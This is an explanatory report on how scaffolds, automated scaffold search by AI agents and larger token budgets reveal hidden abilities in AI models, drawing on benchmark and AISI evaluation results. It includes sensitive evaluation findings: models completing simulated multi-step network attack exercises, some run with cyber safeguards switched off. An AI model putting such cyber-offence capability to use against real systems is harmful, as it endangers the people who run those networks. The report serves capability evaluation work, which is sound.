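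In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tried to isolate the effect of the scaffold. GAIA is a set of questions for general assistants that require web searches, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace ran five models in three scaffolds, with three attempts at each of 139 questions. One scaffold was ReAct, another had the model write a plan and then carry it out from a fresh prompt, and the third divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater.

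The largest gap was for Claude Opus 4.7, which answered 56% of the harder questions correctly with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. This 28-point gap excludes runs that hit a software fault in the connection to Anthropic's models. The fault mostly affected the two planning scaffolds. Across the whole study, 5,907 of the 6,255 planned runs finished, but 18% of Opus's runs with the planner, actor and rater did not. If those runs count as wrong answers, the gap is 14 points. The true gap could be anywhere from 14 to 28 points, or slightly outside that range, because the excluded questions may have been easier or harder than the rest.

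The scaffolds also had different tools. ReAct had a web browser that the agent had to operate page by page, while the other two had a search tool and a text editor, so some of the gap may come from better search. A statistical analysis of the runs without the fault also suggests this, because the two scaffolds with identical tools improved Opus's odds of a correct answer by similar factors, about 3.3 and 3.6. But both scaffolds also include planning, which could explain the improvement instead.

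Starace also switched off the models' built-in reasoning to save money. Without it, a model may gain more than usual from a scaffold that makes it plan, so these gaps could be larger than those in normal use.

Before the experiment, Starace predicted that scaffolds would matter less for more capable models. But on the harder questions, they mattered at least as much for Opus as for Anthropic's smaller models. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, however, the best and worst scaffolds were only 4 points apart on the easier questions and 6 points on the harder ones.

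### Similar scores at very different costs

A scaffold can also change how much computation a model uses per successful task. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026), an ICML workshop paper, tested two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 programming and system administration tasks, with largely the same prompts in each scaffold. For each model, success rates differed by at most 8 percentage points between scaffolds, and most of the differences were too small to distinguish from chance.

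| Scaffold | Qwen 3.6 Plus: success (%) | Tokens per solved task | MiniMax M2.5: success (%) | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48 | 28,142 | 38 | 36,950 |
| OpenHands | 50 | 841,201 | 46 | 843,286 |
| OpenCode | 50 | 1,147,740 | 46 | 1,546,977 |

OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens as Goose per solved task. It took only slightly more steps, so most of the difference came from the amount of text in each step. Vats and Golev did not standardise how the scaffolds count tokens, which may explain some of the gap, but the gap is probably too wide for that to explain all of it.

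The scaffolds also failed in different ways, whichever model they ran. Goose usually stopped when it was stuck. OpenHands more often submitted plausible but wrong work or used up its allowed steps. OpenCode tended to run out of time. The three had nearly equal success rates, but an ability that costs 40 times less is much easier for someone with a small budget to use. An efficient scaffold can therefore give more people access to an ability without raising any test score.

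### Why the results differ

The starting scaffold probably explains more of the variation than anything else. Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessOpt-Bench*, had AI models improve scaffolds of different quality and scored each result by how much of the remaining room for improvement it captured:

gain = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

On GAIA, the mean gain was 31 percentage points when starting from a scaffold that did not work at all, about 9 points from one that already scored 47.5%, and only about 1 point from one that scored 59.6%. The pattern was almost identical on command-line tasks. A study that starts from a crude scaffold will therefore report a much larger effect than one that starts from a decent scaffold, even if the model has the same ability in both.

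Scaffolds also suit some tasks better than others. Ursekar and colleagues ran five existing scaffolds on four sets of tasks without adapting them to the tasks. Each row of the table below uses a single model, and the scores are percentages.

| Task | OpenCode | Goose | OpenHands | mini-swe-agent | Terminus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about office documents | 72.7 | 50.5 | 71.3 | 73.4 | 68.7 |
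| Research in a fixed set of documents | 43.4 | 61.5 | 65.7 | 70.1 | 43.9 |
| Command-line tasks | 60.7 | 43.4 | 39.3 | 36.4 | 33.3 |
| GAIA | 46.9 | 20.7 | 50.8 | 17.2 | 20.2 |

The mini-swe-agent scaffold ranked first on two sets of tasks but last on GAIA, where it scored 34 points lower than OpenHands with the same model. Some low scores may reflect slowness more than inability, because runs that exceeded the time limit scored zero. Even so, a tester who used only one of these scaffolds would have badly underestimated at least one of the models.

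Large gaps are less likely when a task needs little more than a command line. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this holds for strong models on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. A basic prompt and one tool are enough for most of the tasks these models can solve, and the remaining failures come from the model's reasoning.

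A scaffold's effect also depends on the model family, but no consistent pattern has emerged. Starace found that the planner, actor and rater helped Anthropic's models on the harder GAIA questions but made no clear difference to OpenAI's or Google's. In METR's preliminary measurements, by contrast, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 did better in the simple ReAct loop, while OpenAI's GPT-5 did better in Triframe, which has advisers and raters. The two studies used different tasks and scaffolds, so neither result shows that one company's models need more elaborate scaffolds than another's.

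Training has probably reduced what a scaffold can add in well-known areas. METR found the biggest jump, from 5% to 30%, when OpenAI turned a raw model into one that could follow instructions and use tools. Later results on SWE-bench Verified fit this pattern. The best scaffold added 29 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score. *HarnessFlow* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4-mini, a small model from March 2026, scored 67.1% with the test's own basic agent and 68.7% with the best of four widely used scaffolds. The comparison is inexact because the older figure comes from a scaffold built specifically for the test. Still, scaffolds plausibly have less to add when developers have trained models to find faults, run tests and try again. Similarly, users once prompted models to reason step by step, which models now do by default.

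Developers may have done no such training for unfamiliar tasks. METR warned in 2024 that dangerous abilities might have more room for easy improvement than the everyday ones it measured, because OpenAI had presumably worked hardest on the everyday ones.

### AI systems that write scaffolds

These comparisons cover only scaffolds that somebody had already written. By 2025, researchers were using AI agents to search for better ones, and several more groups did so in 2026. In *Meta-Harness*, Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) let a programming agent read the code, scores and full records of every scaffold it had tried, and then write another. They think this kind of search became practical only around early 2026, when programming agents improved sharply.

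Hong and colleagues' system, HarnessFlow, arranges the attempts as a family tree. The starting scaffold is the root, and every new scaffold is a revision of an earlier one. Each round has four steps:

1. The system chooses one of the five best scaffolds so far. A weight of 65% goes to high scores and 35% to scaffolds with few revisions, so that the search does not keep returning to a single favourite.
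2. A programming agent reads the records of earlier runs, looks for the causes of failures and rewrites the scaffold. It can change any part of the program, and it has a library of ready-made components to draw on.
3. The new scaffold attempts a set of practice tasks five times.
4. The system adds the scaffold to the tree, with its score and records, including when the revision made things worse.

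After 15 rounds, the researchers took the scaffold that scored highest on the practice tasks and ran it on test tasks that the search had never used. They did this for six sets of tasks, always with GPT-5.4-mini. The table shows, in per cent, the average for all six sets and the results for three of them.

| Scaffold | Average of six | Online shopping | SWE-bench Verified | Hard programming problems |
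|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting scaffold | 58.6 | 47.8 | 67.1 | 28.3 |
| Claude Code | 61.7 | 57.0 | 65.3 | 30.8 |
| Codex | 64.8 | 66.2 | 68.7 | 30.2 |
| Meta-Harness | 65.5 | 66.3 | 68.8 | 30.1 |
| HarnessFlow | 69.5 | 69.5 | 75.4 | 32.5 |

The search added 11 points on average, and almost 22 on the shopping tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, it found improvements that the widely used scaffolds lacked, including better ways to search a project's history and look up named parts of its code. But Claude Code and Codex are general-purpose products, while HarnessFlow produced a separate scaffold for each set of tasks after practising on similar tasks. The comparison is therefore better evidence of how much a few rounds of specialisation can add than of which scaffold is best overall.

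The researchers repeated the search with the stronger GPT-5.4 on three sets of tasks. The average rose from 74.2% to 83.6%, a gain of about 9 points, compared with about 16 for the smaller model on the same sets. The new scaffolds cost $0.21 per task to run, against $0.23 for the starting ones and $0.67 for Claude Code, so more computation at run time can't explain the improvement with GPT-5.4.

Wang and colleagues are more sceptical. They point out that many studies of automated search use the same tasks for the search and the final score, so the improved scaffold may just contain hints for those tasks. They ran a different search method on 45 Terminal-Bench tasks, chose the best scaffold using 10 others and tested it on the remaining 34. Averaged over three models, the success rate was 63.2% both before and after the search. In another test, running the original scaffold five times and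 letting the model choose among its own answers gave 72.3%, compared with 67.4% for the scaffold found by search.

They got very different results on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of video games in which the agent has to work out the rules and the goal. The starting scaffold was already strong, but when Opus 4.8 could also revise its memory, tools and written skills as it played, its average score rose from 43.3 to 77.5 with the same limit on actions. A weaker OpenAI model's score rose from 21.1 to 38.2. The agents wrote their own tools, such as one that compares two frames of a game to find what has changed. The results show that a good existing scaffold can leave a great deal of ability unused when the task is new to the model. They don't show that the agents found scaffolds that would help elsewhere, because each agent adapted its scaffold to one game at a time.

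Automated search probably works in some cases but not all, since HarnessFlow made gains on unseen tasks while Wang and colleagues reported a null result. HarnessFlow's tasks did not include Terminal-Bench, where improvements may be among the hardest to find. It is also uncertain how much a better scaffold helps with other tasks or models. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), a four-round search raised scores by 0.12 on the three tasks it used, by 0.06 on related tasks and by 0.03 when a different model ran the scaffold. It produced no clear gain on unrelated kinds of task.

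Searching for a scaffold can be very cheap. In *SelfSearch* (2026), a $4.03 search produced a scaffold that solved 73 of 89 Terminal-Bench tasks with an open-weight DeepSeek model, as many as Codex solved with the same model. A small group could afford to repeat this for many other tasks. Such a search can run without marked answers, but it may then find nothing useful. When Wang and colleagues' search had only the agent's own records to learn from, its scaffold scored 67.4%, compared with 68.2% for the original.

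Newer models are also generally better at improving scaffolds. Ursekar and colleagues tested successive Anthropic and OpenAI models released between November 2025 and July 2026. They gave each one the same starting scaffolds to improve for the same target models. In every series, the latest release achieved clearly larger gains than the first, though not every release improved on the one before. The target models had not changed, so over those eight months AI systems became better at bringing out what existing models could already do.

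## How much does a larger computing budget reveal?

The easiest way to get more out of an agent is to let it run for longer. This takes no new code or training, only a larger token budget, which is the cap on how much text the model may read and write during a run. Agents use up tokens quickly because the model rereads its whole prompt at every step. With a prompt of 100,000 tokens, 25 steps use 2.5 million tokens.

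Testers cap the computing budget to keep costs down and results comparable. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests advanced models, has done much of the research into which abilities capped tests miss. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, says that caps used to make little difference because many models soon got stuck and gained little from extra steps. That began to change with the November 2025 models.

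### One long attempt or many short ones

A larger budget allows one long attempt, in which the agent builds on its earlier work, or many short attempts that each start from scratch.

A long attempt gives the agent time to explore, notice its mistakes and fix them, but it eventually fills the model's context window. Many scaffolds therefore use compaction, in which the model summarizes the older material and continues from the summary.

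Dividing a budget into many short attempts gives the agent more chances to succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. When p is 10%, ten attempts give a 65% chance. But repetition only helps if each attempt has enough tokens to finish the task. If a task needs 8 million tokens and the total budget is 50 million, a single attempt has enough, but twenty attempts of 2.5 million tokens each will all run out, so p is zero.

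In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five tests, using a simple ReAct loop. They calculated how the success rate would change if ten shorter attempts shared the token budget of one long attempt. It rose from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions from many subjects. It rose by less than 3 points on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of real software engineering problems. On those two tests, ten attempts did better than one only when the total budget was close to the maximum of 10 or 30 million tokens, because each attempt needed a lot of tokens before it made progress.

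These scores count a success if any of the ten attempts is right, so they assume that someone can pick out the right one. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026), a study of ten leading models, found that the difficulty of doing so was the main limit on the gains from making many attempts. When individual attempts were made longer, performance levelled off. The study didn't use compaction, though, and an agent that does may keep improving for longer.

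### Why a cap cuts off the longest tasks first

In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* compared how long tasks take a skilled person with how many tokens they take an agent. It covered 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of AISI's own cybersecurity tasks. For each task, the researchers took the cheapest success by any agent they had observed. The results roughly followed a power law:

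tokens needed = c × (human time)ᵇ

Here c is a constant, and b was between about 0.7 and 1.0. A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore needs from about five times as many tokens (if b is 0.7) to ten times as many (if b is 1). Across this range, the agent uses no more tokens per hour of human work on a long task than on a short one, so heavy token use on a long task isn't necessarily a sign of waste.

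AISI also gives rough magnitudes: thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour and billions for a week. These grow much faster than the fitted exponent allows, since tokens rise about a thousandfold from a minute to an hour while task length rises only 60-fold, so they are best read as loose illustrations.

Longer tasks take more tokens, so a fixed cap leaves enough for short tasks but stops the agent partway through long ones. A run stopped by the cap gets the same score as one in which the agent had no idea what to do. Token use rises with task length even among the successful runs that used the fewest tokens, so AISI thinks each task requires a minimum number of tokens. However, individual tasks vary widely around the trend, which excludes tasks that no agent has solved, and AISI has checked it in only two fields.

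### What AISI found in cybersecurity

For the March study, AISI worked with Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks. AISI used self-contained cyber tasks, each of which ends when the agent retrieves a hidden piece of text, and raised the token cap to 50 million. Agents solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so steady gains required exponentially more tokens.

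The average run at the 50-million limit cost about $10, and none cost as much as $60. Testing is expensive mainly because it takes many runs. At $10 each, five attempts at each of the full suite's 71 tasks would cost about $3,500 per model. Someone who wants an agent to do one particular job pays for far fewer runs.

AISI's larger exercises simulate whole networks. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, and AISI now estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours, up from 14 in an earlier paper. That paper, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, reports that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59% and required no technical skill from the person running the agent. Anthropic's Opus 4.6, for example, completed an average of 9.8 steps with 10 million tokens and about 16 with 100 million.

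Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to finish the exercise, The Last Ones. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it finished in 3 of 10 attempts, averaged 22 steps, and was still improving at 100 million tokens. The following month, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version finished in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second exercise, which no earlier model had completed, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

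No model completed The Last Ones on a budget below 30 million tokens. A tester who had stopped at 10 million would have concluded that even Mythos Preview could not do it. The exercise is easier than attacking a real network, since it has no active defenders and setting off alarms carries no penalty.

AISI also measured how the budget affects agents' time horizons, using a success rate of 80% instead of METR's usual 50%. For the strongest models of mid-2026, the horizon on the self-contained tasks rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million.

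A budget 20 times as large gave a horizon 7 times as long. If only tokens limited these agents, the power law would predict at least a twentyfold increase. They probably also fail on long tasks for other reasons, such as an early mistake they never detect.

### How many months of progress is that?

AISI estimated in February 2026 that the 80% horizon, measured with 2.5 million tokens, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. This makes it possible to express the effect of the budget in months:

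1. The horizon rose from 2 to 14 hours, a factor of 7.
2. Since 2^2.8 is about 7, this is about 2.8 doublings.
3. At 4.7 months per doubling, 2.8 doublings take about 13 months.

For models released in the year to July 2026, the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. Dividing a doubling time of 4.7 months by 1.6 gives 2.9 months. At that rate, 2.8 doublings take about 8 months.

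The two answers differ because one concerns a future model and the other a past one. Someone who always tested with 2.5 million tokens would have to wait about 13 months for a new model to show a 14-hour horizon under that cap. The 8-month figure means that a model from 8 months earlier, with 50 million tokens, would have matched the newest model with 2.5 million.

Neither figure is precise. The longest task in the suite takes a person 12 hours, so a 14-hour horizon is an extrapolation. Only six tasks take 8 hours or more, and for most of the suite AISI relied on experts' estimates of how long the tasks take instead of timing people. The latest models are also close to the limit of what the suite can measure. Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks on every attempt, even when limited to 2.5 million tokens.

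The doubling time is uncertain too. Leaving out any single model moves it to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, which would change the 13 months to between 12 and 14. But a few months earlier, in November 2025, AISI had put the doubling time at 8 months, and on that figure the larger budget would be worth about 22 months. The 8-month answer also assumes that the small-budget trend still doubled every 4.7 months over the past year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above that trend, so the true answer may be lower.

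Counting in doublings also assumes that each doubling is equally hard. But *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, longer tasks were barely harder for AI than shorter ones. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If cyber tasks behave the same way, part of the 4.7-month trend comes from this easy stretch, since Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, had a horizon of only 16 minutes. Doublings beyond 2 hours would then take longer than 4.7 months, and the larger budget would be worth more than 13 months.

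The sevenfold gain may be an overestimate, because AISI seems to have estimated the small-budget horizon by counting only the successes that came within the first 2.5 million tokens of longer runs. METR (2026) points out that an agent might work differently if it knew its budget, just as a person plans differently with a day for a job than with a week. Agents that knew about the smaller cap might have done better under it. METR does not know how large this effect is.

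### Why newer models gain more

Extra tokens help only while the agent is still making progress. If a model loses track of what it has tried, or cannot recover from an error, it uses the rest of its budget repeating failed attempts. A better model can use the same tokens to find the error and try something else.

McFadyen and colleagues compared earlier and later models on six sets of tasks. They counted a task as solvable by a model if the model solved it in at least two separate runs. Later models could solve more tasks in all six sets, and solved those tasks more reliably in five. They used fewer tokens per solution in only four. Most of the improvement therefore came from solving more tasks, and solving them more reliably, rather than from using fewer tokens.

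Newer models also gained less from splitting the budget across ten attempts. On FrontierMath, three of the four newest did slightly worse with ten short attempts than with one long one, although the test included only twelve problems.

In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) found that performance plateaued in every period of model releases and that the gain per token showed no consistent trend. But the largest budget that still improved performance grew over time. Newer models may gain more simply because their performance plateaus at a larger budget.

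A larger token budget widens the gap between models, but how much depends on whether the gap is measured in time or as a ratio. In AISI's tests, one recent model had a horizon of about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens and 4 hours with 50 million. The frontier was 80 minutes ahead of it with the small budget and 10 hours ahead with the large one. The ratio between their horizons grew only modestly, from 3 to 3.5. AISI also found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on between 10% and 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

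A larger budget is also a poor substitute for a better model. MIRI estimates that a developer who cuts training computation by a factor of 10 needs about 25 times as much computation at run time to make up for it, and that models with more training do better at every budget. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports a large difference between models on Zero Energy, a simulated network with stronger security than The Last Ones. With their cyber safeguards switched off, both Astra models solved it in every run they completed, while the slightly older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

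### Where a larger budget does little

Outside cybersecurity, the gains from extra tokens range from large to almost nothing. The table shows the average gain across six models when McFadyen and colleagues went beyond the usual budget for each of their five tests.

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget tried | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
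| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two software tests, Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, were small partly because the usual budgets are already large. Performance on these tests rose by about 25% between 1 and 10 million tokens. METR's preliminary result for Claude Code looks similar, since quadrupling an already large budget changed little. On some software tasks, however, agents benefit from far more computation. In MirrorCode, a test by the research group Epoch AI, agents have to rebuild existing programs from scratch. One recent model used up to a billion tokens and made progress that earlier models could not, on work that would take an engineer weeks.

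By contrast, a larger budget did not help on HealthBench, which asks medical questions and grades the answers against criteria written by doctors. All six models stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens, even though McFadyen and colleagues allowed more than 600 times as many.

A likely reason is that the agent can run a program it has written but has nothing to check its medical advice against. When the models revised their HealthBench answers, they often replaced a good answer with a worse one. At least one of ten separate attempts was good 78% of the time, compared with 50% for a single attempt, but a user would still have to recognise the good answer. Alternatively, the models may have lacked the medical knowledge, or the small grading model may have missed real improvements.

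Humanity's Last Exam gives clearer evidence that feedback matters, because researchers tested models on it both with and without feedback. Further tries added 25 points to the models' scores when a program told them whether each answer was right, and 9 points when it didn't. Few people have an answer key for the questions they want answered, so the smaller figure is probably the better guide to everyday use.

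### From expensive to common

An ability that appears only with a huge budget is at first available only to people who can pay for it. How long this lasts depends on how fast prices fall. Roodman and Bye's 2026 study for Epoch AI, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimates that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a score of 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

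At that rate, something that costs $10,000 today will cost about $770 in a year and $60 in two. Costs will fall twentyfold, the difference between AISI's two budgets, in about 14 months. The decline is fastest when a level of performance is new, at 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. The capacity of AI chips to run agents also grew 4.6-fold in the year to late 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

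Agents on long tasks may not become cheaper at the same pace. The five tests do not measure open-ended work, which also involves failed attempts, checking and often human approval. Estimates of the pace also vary with the test and the level of performance, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites figures from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year. It also finds that the best available performance keeps getting more expensive, even as each fixed level of performance gets cheaper. There will therefore usually be some abilities that only a few well-funded organisations can afford to bring out, and many of these will be cheap to bring out a year or two later.

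## Why might hidden abilities appear suddenly?

Many hidden abilities can appear at once when someone fixes a bottleneck, which is a missing or weak component that limits a whole system's performance, however good the other components are. Falling prices bring hidden abilities out more gradually, over a year or two.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a job requires an agent to plan, use its tools correctly and recover from its mistakes. The agent plans successfully half the time, uses its tools correctly half the time and recovers one time in ten. If these are independent, it completes 2.5% of jobs. Developers then spend a year raising planning and tool use to 90% each. The agent now completes 8% of jobs, and most people would still call it useless. When somebody raises recovery to 90% as well, the completion rate jumps to 73%.

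The same repair a year earlier would have raised it only from 2.5% to 22.5%. Most of the later jump comes from a year of work on planning and tools that had barely affected the results before the repair. The longer a bottleneck lasts while everything else improves, the larger the jump when it is repaired.

### A hundred steps in a row

Long tasks make the effect stronger because the chances of getting each step right multiply, as with GPT-3's written-out arithmetic. If a single uncorrected error ruins a task of 100 steps, an agent that gets each step right with probability p completes the task with probability p¹⁰⁰. A scaffold that checks every step and repairs nine errors in ten cuts the error rate per step to a tenth.

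| Steps right without the scaffold | Tasks completed | Steps right with the scaffold | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Practically none | 98% | 13% |
| 90% | 0.003% | 99% | 37% |
| 95% | 0.6% | 99.5% | 61% |
| 99% | 37% | 99.9% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 99.99% | 99% |

With this scaffold, the 80% model still fails about seven tasks in eight, so a developer who tried it might well abandon it. The same scaffold takes the 99% model from failing most tasks to completing nine in ten. It adds little to the 99.9% model. A scaffold that was useless on one generation of models can therefore be decisive on the next, but a developer who abandoned it would have to try it again to discover this.

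The picture changes if the question is how long a task the agent can manage. On the same assumptions, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give the number of steps H that an agent completes with probability s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

With the scaffold, the longest task the 80% model has a 50% chance of completing grows from 3 steps to 34, and for the 99% model it grows from 69 steps to 693. Both lengths increase by a factor of 10 or 11. The scaffold looks useless for the 80% model and decisive for the 99% model only because the task has 100 steps, which is still out of reach for the first but easy for the second.

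### Where the steps are not independent

The calculation assumes that errors are equally likely at every step, that one error doesn't affect the next, and that the agent never recovers from an error without help. Real agents violate all three assumptions, and these violations bias the result in different directions.

Sinha and colleagues tested the first two with a task that needs no planning. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Almost every model got the first turn right, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy on the whole task within 15 turns. The researchers then edited the record of earlier turns and found that models made more mistakes when their past answers contained more mistakes. Larger models had the same weakness, but models trained to reason before answering did not. These reasoning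 models also managed far more steps at once, with GPT-5 completing over 2,100 and the next best, Claude 4 Sonnet, completing 432.

When one error makes others more likely, catching it early also prevents some of the later ones, so a checker helps more than the table indicates. Splitting up a task may help for a similar reason. *LEAD* (2026), a study of long puzzles made of simple steps, found that models needed tasks to be split up in this way to stay stable.

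It is harder to establish how often agents recover from mistakes. Ord (2025) showed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that assuming a constant chance of failure for each minute a task would take a human fitted METR's results about as well as METR's own curve. A constant chance would give each agent a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and would suggest that agents seldom recover. Human success fell more slowly on longer tasks, perhaps because people are better at correcting themselves. Ord has since concluded that the agents' failure rate probably falls as a task goes on.

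But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a curve of success rate against task length can't show whether an agent's failure rate changes within a task, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent gets 99.9% of steps right on half of all tasks and 90% on the other half. It completes 67% of 10-step tasks. If its failure rate were the same across all tasks, it would complete about 2% of 100-step tasks, but it actually completes 45%, almost all of them from the easy half. The agent seems to become more reliable as tasks get longer, although its failure rate never changes within any task.

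Repeated runs confirm that difficulty varies a lot. Zhao notes that in METR's data, 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, while independent runs would have given about 60%. Zhao also found that steps can become harder inside a longer task. In four experiments on two open-weight models, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the first steps, even though those steps were the same in both versions.

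Tasks vary in difficulty, and a new scaffold brings the easier ones within reach first, so overall progress should look smoother than it does in the table. The jump on any single task can still be just as steep. The table may also understate the difference between model generations. It assumes every model has a checker that catches nine errors in ten, but the checker is often another copy of the same model, and a weak model will miss more of its own mistakes.

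### The "agency overhang" of 2023

In spring 2023, soon after GPT-4's release, a forum post called *The Agency Overhang* applied the bottleneck idea to agents. It argued that GPT-4 already outdid people at many kinds of quick mental work but was bad at carrying out long plans, such as running a software company. Better scaffolding, fine-tuning or new kinds of training data might supply the missing planning and execution skills, and the danger would be the same whichever came first. Since the other abilities were already in place, AI systems could go from fairly harmless to extremely dangerous in weeks or months, while people still judged them by their earlier poor planning.

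AutoGPT was the obvious candidate. The post's author was unsure how far such programs could go, and did not yet expect an AI system to gain much from rewriting its own scaffold. But one reader who had looked at AutoGPT's code expected it to plan very well with a longer context window and some small refinements.

AutoGPT did worse than METR's basic scaffold, and OpenAI's additional training of GPT-4 helped far more than scaffold work did. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) gives some evidence on why, comparing 31 failed runs by a GPT-4 agent with 32 by a newer agent. The GPT-4 agent tended to repeat actions that had already failed. The newer one was much better at adapting to mistakes and using tools, though it still struggled where it got no clear feedback.

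GPT-4 was probably near the top of the 100-step table, where even a good scaffold leaves most long tasks unfinished. This is an inference, because nobody measured AutoGPT's reliability per step. If it is right, the bottleneck held back less ability than the post suggests. A model that is brilliant at short tasks but gets one step in ten wrong is nearly useless for hundred-step tasks, even though it looks impressive in conversation.

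The gap also closed slowly. *AI Made Developers 19% Slower. Then December Happened* summarises a randomised trial that METR ran two years later with 16 experienced programmers and 246 real tasks. The programmers expected AI tools to speed them up by 24%, but the tools slowed them down by 19%. One participant described models getting stuck in loops on trivial problems.

The 2023 argument was partly right. Its author suggested that training models to work inside a scaffold could help significantly, and this became the main route to improvement. The argument was weaker on timing, because the improvement took years of training runs and anyone could watch it happening.

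### Coding agents in December 2025

The best candidate for a sudden jump came at the end of 2025. In October, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, said of AI agents that "they just don't work". According to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*, he wrote about 80% of his code by hand in November and left about 80% to agents in December. In February 2026, he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since" (quoted in Willison, 2026). He attributed the change to the models becoming more persistent and more coherent over long tasks.

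Two new models had come out shortly before, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The measurements do not show a clear jump in ability. METR had put the 50% time horizon of an earlier November model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at 2 hours 42 minutes and called this an on-trend improvement. Opus 4.5's horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, but the range was from under 2 hours to over 20. According to METR's note on the limits of time horizons, it was unclear whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

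There was no jump at 80% reliability. METR's *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49* reports 80% time horizons of 27 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 32 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. If Opus 4.5 had failed at a constant rate per minute of task length, its 80% horizon would have been about 93 minutes. It completed some long tasks that earlier models couldn't, but still failed at some short ones.

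*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan et al., 2026) tracked Anthropic's Opus models from version 4.1 in August 2025 to version 4.7 in April 2026. The models answered questions about large codebases, wrote tests and reorganised existing code, with 30 tasks of each kind. Every release did better than the one before on all three, and the paper calls the progress "rapid-but-smooth". With so few tasks, the study could have missed a small jump, but it is unlikely to have missed an ability going from not working to working.

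#### Was it the scaffold?

*November Inflection* (2026), an essay by a programmer with almost four decades' experience, credits Opus 4.5 together with the Claude Code scaffold. The scaffold alone is a poor explanation. METR found no clear advantage for Claude Code over a simple loop with Opus 4.5, and its *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) reports that earlier checks, beginning with Claude Code in April 2025, had not shown major improvements either. In *SWE Atlas*, the companies' own scaffolds beat a minimal one by 3 points for Opus 4.6 and by 5.5 for GPT-5.4. Those gains are useful but modest, and Claude Code had already been available for most of the year.

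All these tests had agents working alone, so they say little about how much the scaffold helped a person working alongside one.

#### Or a threshold in usefulness?

A steady improvement in an agent can abruptly change how much people use it. Suppose a programmer needs 60 minutes to write a piece of code by hand. Instructing an agent and checking its work takes 20 minutes, and if the agent fails, the programmer still has to spend the 60 minutes. If the agent succeeds 30% of the time, using it takes 62 minutes on average, so the programmer is better off working by hand. At 40%, the average falls to 56 minutes, and the programmer should give the agent every job of that kind.

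In January 2026, Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, said that the November models had improved incrementally, but enough to cross "an invisible capability line", after which they could solve many harder coding problems.

Willison's own earlier account, *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult* (2025), complicates this. He used a preview of Opus 4.5 for a weekend of large code changes. When the preview expired with work still to do, he went back to the older Sonnet 4.5 and kept working at the same pace. On release day, an expert user could not see the capability line that he saw clearly six weeks later. He suspected that his tasks were too easy to separate the two models.

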